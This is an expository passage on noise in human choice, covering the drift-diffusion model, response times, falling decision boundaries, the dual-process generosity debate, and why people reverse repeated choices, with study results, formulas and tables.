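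All these studies compare different problems, which may differ in ways the researchers didn't measure. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (Witzig, 2024) varied the difficulty of a problem while keeping its payoffs the same. Three hundred participants repeatedly chose between taking money for themselves and giving money to someone else. One group saw the amounts directly, and the other had to add two numbers to work out each amount. The group that had to add responded less to changes in the amounts and gave money away more often. The same loss of sensitivity appeared when participants only had to say which number was larger, so it probably came from the arithmetic rather than from a change in how much they cared about the other person. This is good evidence that difficulty affects choices when the payoffs stay the same, though adding numbers is difficult in a different way from weighing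 tradeoffs.

### What complexity does to estimates of utility

A model that assumes constant noise can get the utilities wrong if some comparisons are noisier than others. Enke and Shubatt show this with 2,678 choices between a lottery and a sure amount. They assumed that the utility of an amount of money *x* is $x^{\alpha}$, where α below 1 means risk aversion and α above 1 means risk seeking. (This α is unrelated to the one for patience.) They estimated α at 0.77 using only the problems in which the lottery paid more on average than the sure amount, and at 1.04 using only those in which it paid less.

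Noise can produce both results, because it pulls choice rates toward 50%. It makes people choose the lottery less often when it is the better option, which looks like caution, and more often when it is the worse option, which looks like a taste for risk. Out-of-sample testing wouldn't catch this bias if both halves of the data contained the same kind of choice problem. The card-betting experiment is less vulnerable to it, since its prizes were spread evenly above and below the fair amount.

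Asking people to state values also has a problem, which is that the option they value more can depend on how they state the value. Shubatt and Yang asked participants about lotteries such as a 19% chance of $23.50 and a 94% chance of $4.75, both of which are worth about $4.47 on average. In direct choices, people usually preferred the safer lottery. But when they had to say how much money each lottery was worth, they valued the riskier one more. Other participants stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each lottery, and they valued the safer one more.

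Shubatt and Yang's explanation is that people who are unsure of a value give answers closer to the middle of the possible range. A 19% chance of $23.50 is hard to compare with a sum of money, and the middle of its range is far above its expected value of $4.47, so people overvalue it. The distortion is smaller when people compare it with a chance of winning $24, because that comparison is easier. Stated values may therefore be a poor guide to the utility difference between two options when one is much harder to price than the other.

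## The drift-diffusion model of a near-tie

The logistic formula predicts how often a person picks each option, but not how long they take. The **drift-diffusion model** predicts both. It assumes that people collect noisy evidence about the options moment by moment and answer once they have enough. The idea comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked out in the 1940s when to stop collecting data and choose between two hypotheses. Psychologists adopted it around 1960, and in 1978 Roger Ratcliff applied it to memory in a form that researchers still use.

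### From evidence to an answer

Suppose someone is choosing between chocolate and crackers, and chocolate is worth more to them. In the simplest version of the model, the choice goes like this:

1. The person looks at the two snacks, which takes some non-decision time.
2. The evidence starts at zero, midway between a boundary at +*a* for chocolate and one at −*a* for crackers.
3. On average, the evidence moves toward chocolate by *v* per second. This speed is the **drift rate**, and researchers usually assume that it is proportional to the utility difference.
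4. Noise also pushes the evidence up and down at random. The noise that builds up over one second has a standard deviation of 1, and over four seconds it has a standard deviation of 2, because it grows with the square root of time.
5. The person answers as soon as the evidence reaches either boundary. Adding the non-decision time gives the response time.

The **boundary** *a* is the amount of evidence the person requires before choosing, so it is higher for a cautious person. Researchers set the noise to 1 by convention, because only the sizes of *v* and *a* relative to the noise affect behavior. At a near-tie, *v* is close to zero, so the noise mostly determines which boundary the evidence reaches.

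*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the results for a constant boundary:

$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The choice probability follows the logistic formula with *d* = 2*av*. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that without the response times, the model reduces to the standard economic model of choice.

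The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(*av*), is close to *av* when *av* is small and levels off at 1 when *av* is large. The formula for the mean decision time comes from equating two expressions for the average evidence at the moment of the answer. Evidence grows by *v* per second on average, so the first expression is *v* times the mean decision time. The evidence is at +*a* or −*a* when the answer is given, so the second is *a* times the difference between the chances of a right and a wrong answer. If *a* and *v* are both 1, those chances are 0.88 and 0.12, and the mean decision time is 0.76 seconds.

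As *v* approaches zero, the mean decision time approaches *a*². Even an exact tie gets decided, because noise eventually pushes the evidence to one side. The typical distance covered by noise grows with the square root of time, so someone who requires twice as much evidence takes four times as long, on average, to settle a tie.

The table gives the results for *a* = 1, with times in seconds. The last two columns show how much single decisions vary around the mean.

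| *v* | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean decision time | Standard deviation | Decisions over 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1% |

Accuracy changes fastest near a tie, but response time hardly changes there. The mean time falls by 8% between *v* = 0 and *v* = 0.5, compared with 37% between *v* = 1 and *v* = 2. Response times are therefore most useful for telling a clear preference from an even clearer one, which is why researchers also use the model in reverse, to estimate utility from response times.

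### What one slow answer shows

At an exact tie, the standard deviation of decision time is 0.82 seconds, nearly as large as the mean. About 31% of decisions take less than half a second, and 20% take more than a second and a half. A decision that slow is 14 times as likely at a tie as at *v* = 2, but only twice as likely as at *v* = 1, where the person picks the better option 88% of the time. One slow answer is therefore good evidence against a strong preference, but it does little to distinguish a near-tie from a moderate preference.

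A slow answer is even weaker evidence of a near-tie if we don't know how cautious the person is. Someone with a boundary of 1.5 and a drift rate of 1 picks the better option 95% of the time and takes 1.36 seconds on average, which is longer than someone with a boundary of 1 takes on an exact tie. So it makes more sense to compare a slow answer with the same person's other answers than with someone else's.

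Experiments suggest that drift and boundary are separate. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, report that harder stimuli lower the quality of the evidence, whereas telling people to be fast or accurate changes how much evidence they require. But these experiments used quick perceptual tasks. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling response times for two choice decisions*, say the model is mainly meant for tasks with response times under a second, and they think much longer decisions probably involve several attempts. Choices between snacks take a few seconds, which is already somewhat outside that range, and a person who spends minutes comparing two pieces of text is even further outside it.

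### Why errors can be slow or fast

In the simplest version of the model, wrong answers take exactly as long as correct ones. Every path that the evidence can take to the wrong boundary has a mirror image that reaches the correct boundary at the same moment. The drift makes the mirror image more likely by a factor of $e^{2av}$, however long the path takes. If *a* and *v* are both 1, correct answers are 7.4 times as common as wrong ones among both fast and slow answers.

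In the line experiments, though, errors were often slower than correct answers when people had time to be accurate, and faster when they had to hurry. Small changes to the model produce either pattern. In this table, the boundary is 1 throughout:

| Version | Errors | Mean time, correct | Mean time, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift always 1, start midway | 12% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Drift 0 or 2, equally often | 26% | 0.66 | 0.98 |
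| Drift always 1, start at +0.5 or −0.5, equally often | 19% | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Ratcliff let the drift rate vary from trial to trial to explain errors that are slower than correct answers. If a person's attention wanders, the same pair may have a drift of 2 on one occasion and 0 on another. Nearly all the errors occur when the drift is 0, and those decisions are slow. At each drift rate, errors take as long as correct answers, so errors are slower overall only because a larger share of them come from the slow trials. Mixing easy and hard pairs has the same effect.

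Variation in the starting point, by contrast, makes errors faster than correct responses. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* explains that most errors then happen on trials where the evidence starts near the wrong boundary and doesn't have far to go. People in a hurry may make fast errors because they set a lower boundary, so the same variation in the starting point covers more of the distance. In the simulations in *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference*, removing the variation in both drift and starting point eliminated the difference between error times and correct times.

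A person may also be biased toward the same option every time, perhaps because it is on the left. If the evidence always starts at +0.5 and the options are exactly tied, the person picks the favored option 75% of the time and takes 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 1.00 seconds without the bias. A bias can therefore look like a real preference in both choices and times. One sign of bias is a difference in time between the two answers, here 0.58 seconds for the favored option and 1.25 for the other.

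It's less certain that varying drift causes slow errors. Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth (2026), in *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability*, tested this with data from 132 people who studied lists of words and then judged whether each test word had been on a list. When the word had been on a list, people took 253 milliseconds longer on average to miss it than to recognize it. The standard model attributes this to random changes in drift. If those changes are real, the part of the variation that the model treats as random should shrink once the model includes things that affect memory, such as how common a word is, how long ago the person studied it and their brain activity on that trial.

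The random part shrank in simulated data, even when Sun and colleagues made the measurements noisy. It hardly shrank in the real data, although the added measurements accounted for a lot of the variation in drift. The researchers concluded that something else must contribute to the slow errors. One candidate is a boundary that falls during the decision.

### When the boundary falls

A constant boundary is the best policy for someone who loses a fixed amount of reward for each second they take and knows how large the difference in value is, but not which option is better. If this person's evidence is back at zero after ten seconds, they face the same problem as at the start, so they should require as much evidence as before.

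People choosing between snacks rarely know in advance how much better one is than the other. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, worked out when a person in this position should stop deliberating. If the evidence is still near zero after ten seconds, the snacks are probably close in value, because a large difference would probably have brought the evidence to a boundary already. Picking the worse snack would then matter little, so further thought isn't worth the time. The person should therefore require less and less evidence as time passes. In the long run, the best boundary falls in inverse proportion to time.

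A falling boundary makes later answers less accurate. Fudenberg and colleagues show that the odds of a correct answer depend on the height of the boundary at the moment the person stops:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct at time } t)}{P(\text{wrong at time } t)} = e^{2v\,b(t)}$$

Here *b*(*t*) is the boundary after *t* seconds. Suppose it is 1/(1 + 2*t*), which starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 after half a second and 0.25 after a second and a half. If the drift rate is 1, an answer that comes almost at once is right 88% of the time. Accuracy falls to 73% for answers given after half a second and 62% for those given after a second and a half. Accuracy doesn't change with time if the boundary is constant, and later answers are more accurate if it rises.

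The best boundary can rise for a while before it falls. How much better one option must look for the person to stop has to fall over time, but that estimate depends on the average evidence per second, not the total. A total of 1 suggests a much larger difference after one second than after four, so the required total can rise even as the required difference falls. Accuracy on a single repeated pair may therefore also rise at first. But averaged over all the pairs a person faces, later answers are never more accurate than earlier ones, provided the person has realistic expectations about how much the options differ.

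Other predictions concern differences between tasks and people. Someone should spend longer choosing between two houses than between two lunches, even if the utility difference is the same, because the houses could have differed by much more. A person whose time is more valuable should have a lower boundary throughout the decision, which makes them faster and less accurate. People who answer quickly may therefore make more errors than slower people, even if each person makes fewer errors on their own fast answers.

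It would be wrong to infer a falling boundary whenever slow answers are less accurate, because mixing pairs of different difficulty produces the same pattern. Suppose the drift rates of the pairs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*, and the boundary stays at *a*. A result by Fudenberg and colleagues then gives the accuracy of answers at time *t*:

$$P(\text{correct at time } t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{t + 1/s^2}}\right)$$

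With *a* = 1 and *s* = 1, answers given after a quarter of a second are right 81% of the time, compared with 76% after one second and 69% after three seconds. Accuracy falls because more of the slow trials are near-ties, not because the person is less careful on them.

Fudenberg and colleagues looked for falling boundaries in data from an earlier experiment, in which 39 people rated 70 foods from −10 to +10 and then made 100 choices between pairs. They assumed that the drift rate equals the difference in ratings and fitted a boundary that could either fall or stay constant. The fitted boundary fell significantly for all but three people. The raw response times are less decisive, because only 12 people showed a significant difference in time between correct and wrong answers. All 12 were faster when correct. Seven people took longer on average when correct, but those differences could easily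 be chance.

The ratings are a weak point in this analysis. If they are as imperfect as the snack bids, pairs with the same difference in ratings have different drift rates. This alone would make later answers less accurate, and the fitted boundary could fall as a result.

Bhui (2019), in *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making*, avoided the problem by setting the values himself. On each trial, 23 students at Caltech saw 100 dots, some moving left, some moving right and the rest moving at random. They chose a direction and earned money for every dot moving that way, so mistakes on hard trials cost little. He told them how the numbers of dots varied, as the theory requires. A falling boundary fitted better than a constant one for 21 of the 23 students. After adjusting for the difference in value, accuracy fell by about one percentage point per second of response time. Typical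 answers took about four seconds, and some took more than ten.

Constant and falling boundaries predicted average times and accuracy almost equally well, but their predictions differed for the slowest answers. With a constant boundary, some hard trials should last a very long time, but people stopped deliberating sooner. A study that reports only average times is therefore unlikely to show whether the boundary fell.

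To keep his models simple, Bhui left out random variation in drift, which can also make slow answers less accurate. He also notes that the most comprehensive comparison of earlier perception experiments mostly favored constant boundaries. But in many perception experiments, a correct answer earns the same on hard trials as on easy ones. Someone comparing two snacks has less to gain from a hard choice, and so has more reason to stop deliberating early. The case for falling boundaries is probably stronger for preferences than for perception, though it isn't settled for either.

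Fudenberg and colleagues also proved that almost any boundary is optimal for some pattern of time costs. If each extra second costs much less than the one before, for instance, the best boundary could rise. Their prediction of a falling boundary depends on a roughly constant cost per second, so finding a constant boundary wouldn't show that people choose badly.

### Careful thought or a close call

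Some psychologists and economists instead interpret response times using dual-process theories, which hold that the mind has a fast, automatic process and a slow, deliberate one. In the simplest version, quick answers reflect intuition and slow ones reflect careful thought. If slow answers come from careful thought, we might trust them more, but if they come from near-ties, we should expect more errors among them.

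The dispute has mostly been about generosity. In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people who decided quickly gave more to a common pool, and took this as a sign that cooperation is intuitive. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, argued that the result depends on how attractive the experimenter makes giving. When most people clearly prefer one option, whether giving or keeping the money, choices of that option will be fast.

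They tested this by repeating the experiment with 175 people in groups of four. Each person had 40 units and decided how many to contribute at each of three rates of return. Every unit contributed paid each member of the group 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units.

| Return to each member | Average contribution | Faster half of people | Slower half of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
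| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Fast responders gave less than slow ones when giving was expensive and more when it was cheap. The difference at the middle rate could be due to chance. If giving were always the intuitive response, fast responders should have given more at all three rates. The drift-diffusion model doesn't strictly apply here, since people chose an amount from 0 to 40 rather than one of two options, but one would expect this reversal if people decide faster when their preference is stronger.

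In another experiment, 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish and a more generous division of money. Their selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and their generous ones 3.1. But they chose the selfish option 64% of the time, and they more often had a strong preference for it than for the generous one. Once Krajbich and colleagues adjusted for the difference in utility, selfish and generous choices took about equally long. They had estimated the utilities from the choices alone, without using response times, so their method didn't guarantee this result.

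They also showed that an experimenter can easily create a difference in speed. In data from 41 people choosing between $25 now and more money later, choosing the immediate money took about as long as choosing to wait. They then dropped the trials on which waiting would look attractive to a typical person. In the remaining trials, choices of immediate money were about a tenth of a second faster, which someone might take as evidence that impatience is intuitive. That difference also disappeared after they adjusted for strength of preference.

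These results are strong evidence against labeling a choice intuitive because it is fast. Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016), in *Fairness is intuitive*, point out that a fast answer need not be intuitive, even if intuitive answers are fast. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* adds that the faster of two decisions may still be slow enough to involve deliberation. For example, a selfish choice that takes 2.8 seconds is too slow to be a reflex.

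But many dual-process theories don't attach such labels. Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking fast and slow*, reply that in newer versions of these theories, deliberation begins when a person notices a conflict between two possible answers. Both accounts then predict that conflict slows people down, so a slow answer to a close choice isn't evidence for one over the other.

They suggest that a different kind of data could separate the accounts. Suppose a group contains 995 nurses and 5 doctors, and a description of one member, Paul, sounds like a doctor. People who say Paul is a doctor take longer than they do when the numbers and the description agree. This delay shrinks if the split is 700 to 300, but people who say he is a nurse take about as long with either split. The simplest drift-diffusion model predicts that a change in drift affects the times of both answers,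 even if the evidence starts closer to "doctor". Pennycook and colleagues explain the result by arguing that people who say "nurse" have to override the stereotype, which takes the same effort with either split, while some who say "doctor" never notice the conflict. The result might also arise because different kinds of people give the two answers.

Another test is whether fast answers depend on the payoffs. If they come from an intuition that ignores payoffs, they should favor the same option whatever it pays, and slow answers should follow the payoffs more closely. The drift-diffusion model with a constant boundary predicts that fast answers to a given pair follow the payoffs just as closely as slow ones. In the contribution experiment, as the return rose, the faster half went from giving 14% to 70%, while the slower half went from 38% to 58%. This is hard to reconcile with an intuition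 that ignores payoffs, although the faster half didn't consist of the same people at each return.

Making people answer quickly is a more direct test. In the simplest drift-diffusion model, a person in a hurry lowers the boundary, which moves their choices toward 50% but never past it. Someone who normally gives 30% of the time might give 40% of the time under pressure, but not 70%. A shift past 50% would require either a separate intuitive process or a starting point closer to giving. Researchers could tell these apart by varying how much giving costs under the same time pressure. People with a starting bias would still be sensitive to the cost, whereas people with an automatic impulse to give might not be.

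## Why people choose differently when asked the same question twice

In the drift-diffusion model, a person who faces the same pair twice collects fresh evidence each time, so the two answers may differ. **Repeat consistency** is the share of repeated pairs on which a person makes the same choice both times. Suppose someone chooses A with probability *p* on each occasion, and the first answer has no influence on the second. They choose A twice with probability *p*² and B twice with probability (1 − *p*)², so

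$$P(\text{same choice twice}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Some experiments ask the same question three or four times, and the same reasoning applies to those.

| *p* | Same choice twice | Same choice three times | Same choice four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

People can reverse their choices more often than they pick the option they like less. Someone who picks their favorite with probability *p* = 0.9 reverses on 18% of repeated pairs, because a reversal occurs whenever they pick the other option on just one of the two occasions. Someone with a mild preference (*p* = 0.6) is barely more consistent than someone tossing a coin.

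Solving the formula for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2c - 1}}{2}$$

where *c* is the repeat consistency. If *c* is 68%, *p* is 0.8. But this assumes that *p* is the same for every pair. A person could also reach 68% by never reversing on 36% of the pairs and tossing a coin for the rest. They would then pick their favorite 68% of the time on average, not 80%.

### When the answers aren't independent

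Memory makes people look more consistent than they are. If someone with *p* = 0.6 remembers and repeats their first answer a third of the time, and otherwise decides afresh, their repeat consistency is also 68%. Learning and changes of taste usually have the opposite effect. Someone who chooses A 90% of the time on Monday but only 10% of the time on Friday will give matching answers 18% of the time. The formula can't produce a rate below 50%, so a rate that low suggests the person's preference has changed.

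Experimenters usually put other questions between the repeats and don't tell participants that any question will come up again. Wilcox (2024), in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, tested whether choices in this kind of experiment depend on the previous choice. He gave 204 people 100 choices between a riskier and a safer lottery, with 12 of the pairs appearing twice, 50 questions apart. Each repeated pair came once right after a question on which most people would take the risk, and once right after one on which most would play safe.

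People were no more or less likely to take a risk after just taking one. They also didn't become more cautious between the first half and the second, although several earlier experiments had found such a drift. This is some evidence against carryover from one question to the next, but it reveals little about whether people remembered a question when it was repeated. Wilcox had to assume that nothing carried over across the 50 questions.

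### How often people reverse

Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2010), in *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions*, report that people commonly reverse 15% to 30% of their choices when lottery questions are repeated. If *p* were the same for every pair, it would be between about 0.82 and 0.92. Among the experiments they cite, Hey and Orme (1994) repeated their questions on different days, while Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, repeated theirs within minutes. A change in circumstances might explain some reversals over several days, but is unlikely to explain reversals within minutes.

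Ballinger and Wilcox also tested six assumptions that researchers use to draw conclusions from noisy choices. Their data supported one assumption about pooled choices and one about individual choices. But Ballinger and Wilcox rejected every assumption about differences between people that would have made the pooled choices informative. Converting a group's reversal rate into a *p* for its typical member is therefore risky.

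In an experiment by Loomes and Sugden, 92 people chose between the same 45 pairs of lotteries twice. In 40 of the pairs, each lottery had some advantage over the other, and people changed their choice in 676 of 3,680 cases, or 18.4%. In the other five pairs, one lottery **dominated** the other, meaning it was at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The better lottery usually had a 5-percentage-point higher chance of the best prize and a correspondingly lower chance of the worst. People chose the worse lottery in only 13 of 920 choices, or 1.4%.

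In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) gave 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of lotteries four times each, in random order. In 18.8% of cases, a student didn't make the same choice all four times. This reflects much more consistent behavior than the 18.4% figure does, because four answers leave more room for a change than two. If we compare the answers two at a time, only about 10% of the comparisons show a reversal.

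How often students varied their answers depended heavily on the pair. They did so in about 50% of cases for four pairs that earlier researchers had labeled "hard", 1.5% for "easy" pairs, and 16% for 30 new pairs, most of them in between. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues estimated utilities from 20 other choices to measure how close each student was to indifference. Across the 37 pairs, students answered more consistently when the average utility difference was larger (correlation 0.71).

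### Noise, changing tastes or a deliberate mix

There are three main explanations for reversals:

- **Noise added to a fixed utility.** The person always values A above B, but noise sometimes makes B look better, as in Thurstone's model and the drift-diffusion model.
- **Preferences that vary.** The person correctly picks what they prefer at the time, but may feel bold at one moment and cautious the next.
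- **Deliberate randomization.** The person wants a mixture of A and B, and gives different answers to get it.

When someone gives different answers to the same question, one must be a mistake if their utility is fixed and the options aren't exactly tied. If their preferences vary, both answers can be right. If they are mixing their answers on purpose, the answers can only be judged together.

The first two explanations are hard to tell apart because they can lead to the same formula. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) notes that economists add one random term to utility and may interpret it as noisy perception, fluctuating tastes or differences between people.

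People may choose differently the second time because their preferences vary or because random noise affects their choices. These explanations make different predictions when one option dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good in every outcome and better in some. Loomes and colleagues give the example of two lotteries that each have a 50% chance of paying €20. If you lose, one pays 5 cents and the other pays nothing. If only preferences vary, people should never pick the worse lottery, because nobody ever prefers nothing to 5 cents. But the lotteries are almost equal in value, so if the noise is independent and as large as for other pairs, people should pick the worse one nearly half the time.

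The 1.4% in the experiment is much closer to never. In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* (1998), Loomes and Sugden concluded that a standard noise model predicts too many such choices and that varying preferences can't explain the few that occurred. Occasional lapses of attention could explain those.

This is good evidence against noise of a constant size, but not against noise in general. People may notice that one lottery is better in every respect and choose it without estimating values. Noise may also be smaller for these pairs because they involve no tradeoffs, as Shubatt and Yang's results suggest.

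Loomes and colleagues devised another test that doesn't rely on dominance. For each of six lotteries, they asked people six times what sure amount of money would be as good as the lottery, and six times what chance of winning €120 would be as good. Suppose people's money answers vary more for the riskier of two lotteries. If this is because the riskier lottery has more noise, their answers about the chance of winning €120 should also vary more for that lottery.

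If people's preferences vary, the opposite should happen. A bold mood greatly raises the cash value a person gives a risky lottery, but raises that of a safe one only a little. When people instead state a lottery's value as a chance of winning €120, the same mood makes that chance more attractive too, because it is itself very risky. The risky lottery's appeal rises about as much as the chance's, but the safe lottery's rises less, so the safe lottery's stated value varies more. Loomes and colleagues concluded that their results raised serious doubts about the usual noise models and that varying preferences might be a better starting point. However, some people's preferences also seemed to form cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A) too systematically for random error to explain.

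### Asking three times in a row

Neither test addresses deliberate randomization. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested for it by telling people in advance that they would see the same question three times in a row. They reasoned that a person's mood is unlikely to change between consecutive questions, and that someone who has just decided has no reason to gather more evidence. Under these assumptions, noise and varying preferences both predict three identical answers, and only someone who wants a mixture would vary them.

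Eighty UCLA students first answered ten questions several times each, with other questions in between and without being told that questions would repeat. Later they answered seven of the ten three times in a row. In one "hard" question, they chose between a risky lottery that paid $0.50 or $4.50 with equal probability and a safer one that paid between $1.60 and $2.80. The experimenters paid for one randomly selected round. If it was one of the three in a row, someone who had picked the risky lottery twice and the safer one once had in effect chosen a two-thirds chance of the risky lottery.

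| | Repeats far apart, no warning | Repeats in a row, announced |
|---|---|---|
| Varied their answers at least once | 90% | 71% |
| Varied on a hard question, average of four | 46% | 41% |
| Varied on at least one easy question | 3% | 6% |
| Median time for first answer, hard questions | 10 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Median time for third answer, hard questions | 6 seconds | 2 seconds |

People varied their answers to the hard questions almost as often when they knew a question was being repeated as when they didn't. At the end, 79% of those who had varied their answers when a question was repeated in a row said they had done so on purpose, and 12% said they had changed their mind. Most of those who did it on purpose mentioned hedging, diversification or differences in risk. Also, 29% of the students paid 5 cents at least once to have a computer choose for them by coin toss.

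The result also holds for larger stakes and for choices that don't involve lotteries. When Agranov and Ortoleva put one of the hard questions to 26 Caltech students with prizes ten times as large, half varied their answers. So did 34% of 47 people choosing between payments at different dates and 42% of 57 people choosing how to divide money among three people.

People may prefer a coin toss between two lotteries to either lottery when they are unsure which standard to apply. If one lottery is worth $3 by one standard and $1 by another, and the other lottery is the reverse, a coin toss between them is worth roughly $2 by both. A person who wants to avoid the worst case would prefer the toss. In expected utility theory, by contrast, a coin toss is worth the average of the two lotteries' values, so it can't be better than the better lottery.

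The test depends on noise and mood staying the same between consecutive questions, and Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data don't rule out a new random influence each time. They argue that the fast second and third answers show that people weren't deciding again. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that people who have just read the lotteries need less time to read them again, which would shorten non-decision time without making choices less noisy. They also suggest that announcing the repeats may have hinted to the students that they were supposed to vary their answers.

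### Whether deliberate mixing explains ordinary reversals

Agranov and Ortoleva took their results to mean that most people reverse their choices deliberately, even when the repeated questions are far apart. They argued that closeness in utility couldn't explain the reversals, because hard questions had more of them even after adjustment for the difference in expected utility.

That argument is weak, because the hard questions were also the ones with the closest options. The average payouts differed by at most 36 cents in the hard questions and by at least 75 cents in the easy ones, with no questions in between, so being hard was nearly the same as being close in utility. Agranov and Ortoleva had designed the hard questions using a pilot experiment to find pairs that split people about evenly and took them a long time, as one would expect of near-ties. The questions in which one option was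 clearly better than the other in every respect are better evidence that utility difference isn't the full explanation. Nobody reversed between a sure $4.90 and a sure $5.15, although the difference was only 25 cents.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested the link between mixing and reversals directly. After the Zurich students had made each choice four times, they saw every pair again and could set their chance of getting each lottery to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Someone who had wanted a 75% chance of one lottery could have picked it in exactly three of the four earlier choices.

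The students asked for a mixture in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total. Their four earlier choices matched that mixture in only 15% of these cases, and in 61% they had picked the same lottery all four times. An exact match is a strict test because the students didn't know there would be four repeats. But if they had drawn at random each time with the chances they wanted, they would have matched in about 40% of these cases and made the same choice all four times in about 25%. In about half of the cases in which students had varied their answers, they later asked for one lottery with certainty.

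The students who reversed their choices more often also tended to ask for more mixtures. This doesn't show that they reversed in order to mix, because a student who is often close to indifference has a reason to do both.

In another experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked 221 people the seven questions that Agranov and Ortoleva had repeated in a row, but spread out the repetitions and didn't announce them. About 90% of participants noticed that some questions came up again, and 84% of those said they had tried to be consistent. Only ten people mentioned hedging. When a coin toss was available, participants chose it 12% of the time if it was free and 4.5% if it cost money. They still varied their answers in 32% of cases.

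Some people clearly like to mix their answers, especially when an experiment makes it easy, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept this. So if someone knows a question is a repeat and answers it differently, the change shouldn't count as a mistake without further evidence. Deliberate mixing is a much less convincing explanation when the repeats are unannounced and far apart, though a reversal may still reflect a different mood rather than an error. Researchers who repeat questions to measure noise, whether about lotteries or language-model responses, should space the repeats out and avoid announcing them.

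## Response time and confidence as predictors of reversal

A person's response time and reported confidence both help predict whether they would give the same answer again, though other things also affect both. Such predictions are useful because asking every question twice doubles the work.

### Slower answers and later reversals

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, analyzed choices about risk, delay and sharing. In the risk experiment, 39 people chose between a sure amount and a gamble with equal chances of a gain and a loss. They answered 138 questions, then answered them again in a new order, with no time limit. In the delay experiment, 41 people chose between $25 now and up to $54 in 7 to 200 days. They had three seconds for each choice and saw 108 questions twice. In the sharing experiment, 30 people had ten seconds to choose between two divisions of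 money with a stranger. They saw each question only once, so their answers can't show reversals.

From each person's choices, the researchers estimated how strongly the person disliked losses, delays or unequal divisions. For each question, they then calculated the indifference point, which is how strong that dislike would have to be for someone to value the two options equally. For example, under the discount formula that Chabris and colleagues used, a person with a discount rate α of 0.02 is indifferent between $25 today and $40 in 30 days, because 40/(1 + 0.02 × 30) = 25. In all the experiments, people were slowest on questions whose indifference point matched their own estimate, and faster when it was higher or lower.

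People's slower answers were also less consistent with their other choices. The table splits each person's answers into a faster and a slower half and shows how often the person chose the option with the higher estimated utility in each half. The last two columns give the median time people took to give their first answer to a repeated question.

| Choices | Time limit | Faster half | Slower half | First answer, later repeated | First answer, later reversed |
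|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | None | 89% | 80% | 1.40 s | 2.36 s |
| Delay | 3 s | 79% | 71% | 1.17 s | 1.36 s |
| Sharing | 10 s | 94–96% | 88–90% | – | – |

The gap in median response time between reversed and repeated answers was much smaller in the delay experiment. The three-second limit may be part of the reason, since it kept people from spending longer on near-ties. The medians don't show how often people reverse slow answers, which someone would need to know to decide which questions to ask again.

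### Why time adds to the estimated utility difference

People are slow to choose between options of nearly equal value and often reverse those choices, so we should expect some link between response time and reversal. But response time still predicted reversals after Konovalov and Krajbich adjusted for the estimated utility difference. In the simplest drift-diffusion model, slow answers to a given pair are as accurate as fast ones, so this shouldn't happen if the estimate is exact.

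One explanation is that the estimate isn't exact. A single number for each person can't capture everything that makes a question hard for them, and the values can change. Zylberberg and colleagues found that the value people placed on snacks changed during a session. Two pairs with the same estimated difference may therefore have different drift rates, and the drift rate for a single pair may vary between occasions.

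The chance that a person will reverse their first answer differs between these possibilities. The table shows this chance, calculated for a boundary of 1.

| Drift rate | First answer took under 0.5 s | First answer took over 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 0 for half the pairs, 2 for the other half | 19% | 47% |
| 0 or 2 at random each time a pair appears | 34% | 48% |

If the drift rate is a lasting feature of the pair, a slow first answer suggests that the person is close to indifferent and will be again next time. If the drift rate varies at random between occasions, a slow first answer shows only that the person found the choice hard that time. They are still likely to reverse it, because the first answer was little better than a guess. But a fast first answer is then weaker evidence that they will choose the same way again, because they may find the choice hard next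 time.

Konovalov and Krajbich also mention starting-point bias, such as a lean toward safe options before the person has looked at the amounts. In the earlier example of a biased choice between tied options, the person was faster when they picked the favored one. They reverse a choice of the favored option 25% of the time and a choice of the other option 75% of the time. Their slower answers are therefore less stable, even though the utility difference is always zero.

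### Ranking people by their response times

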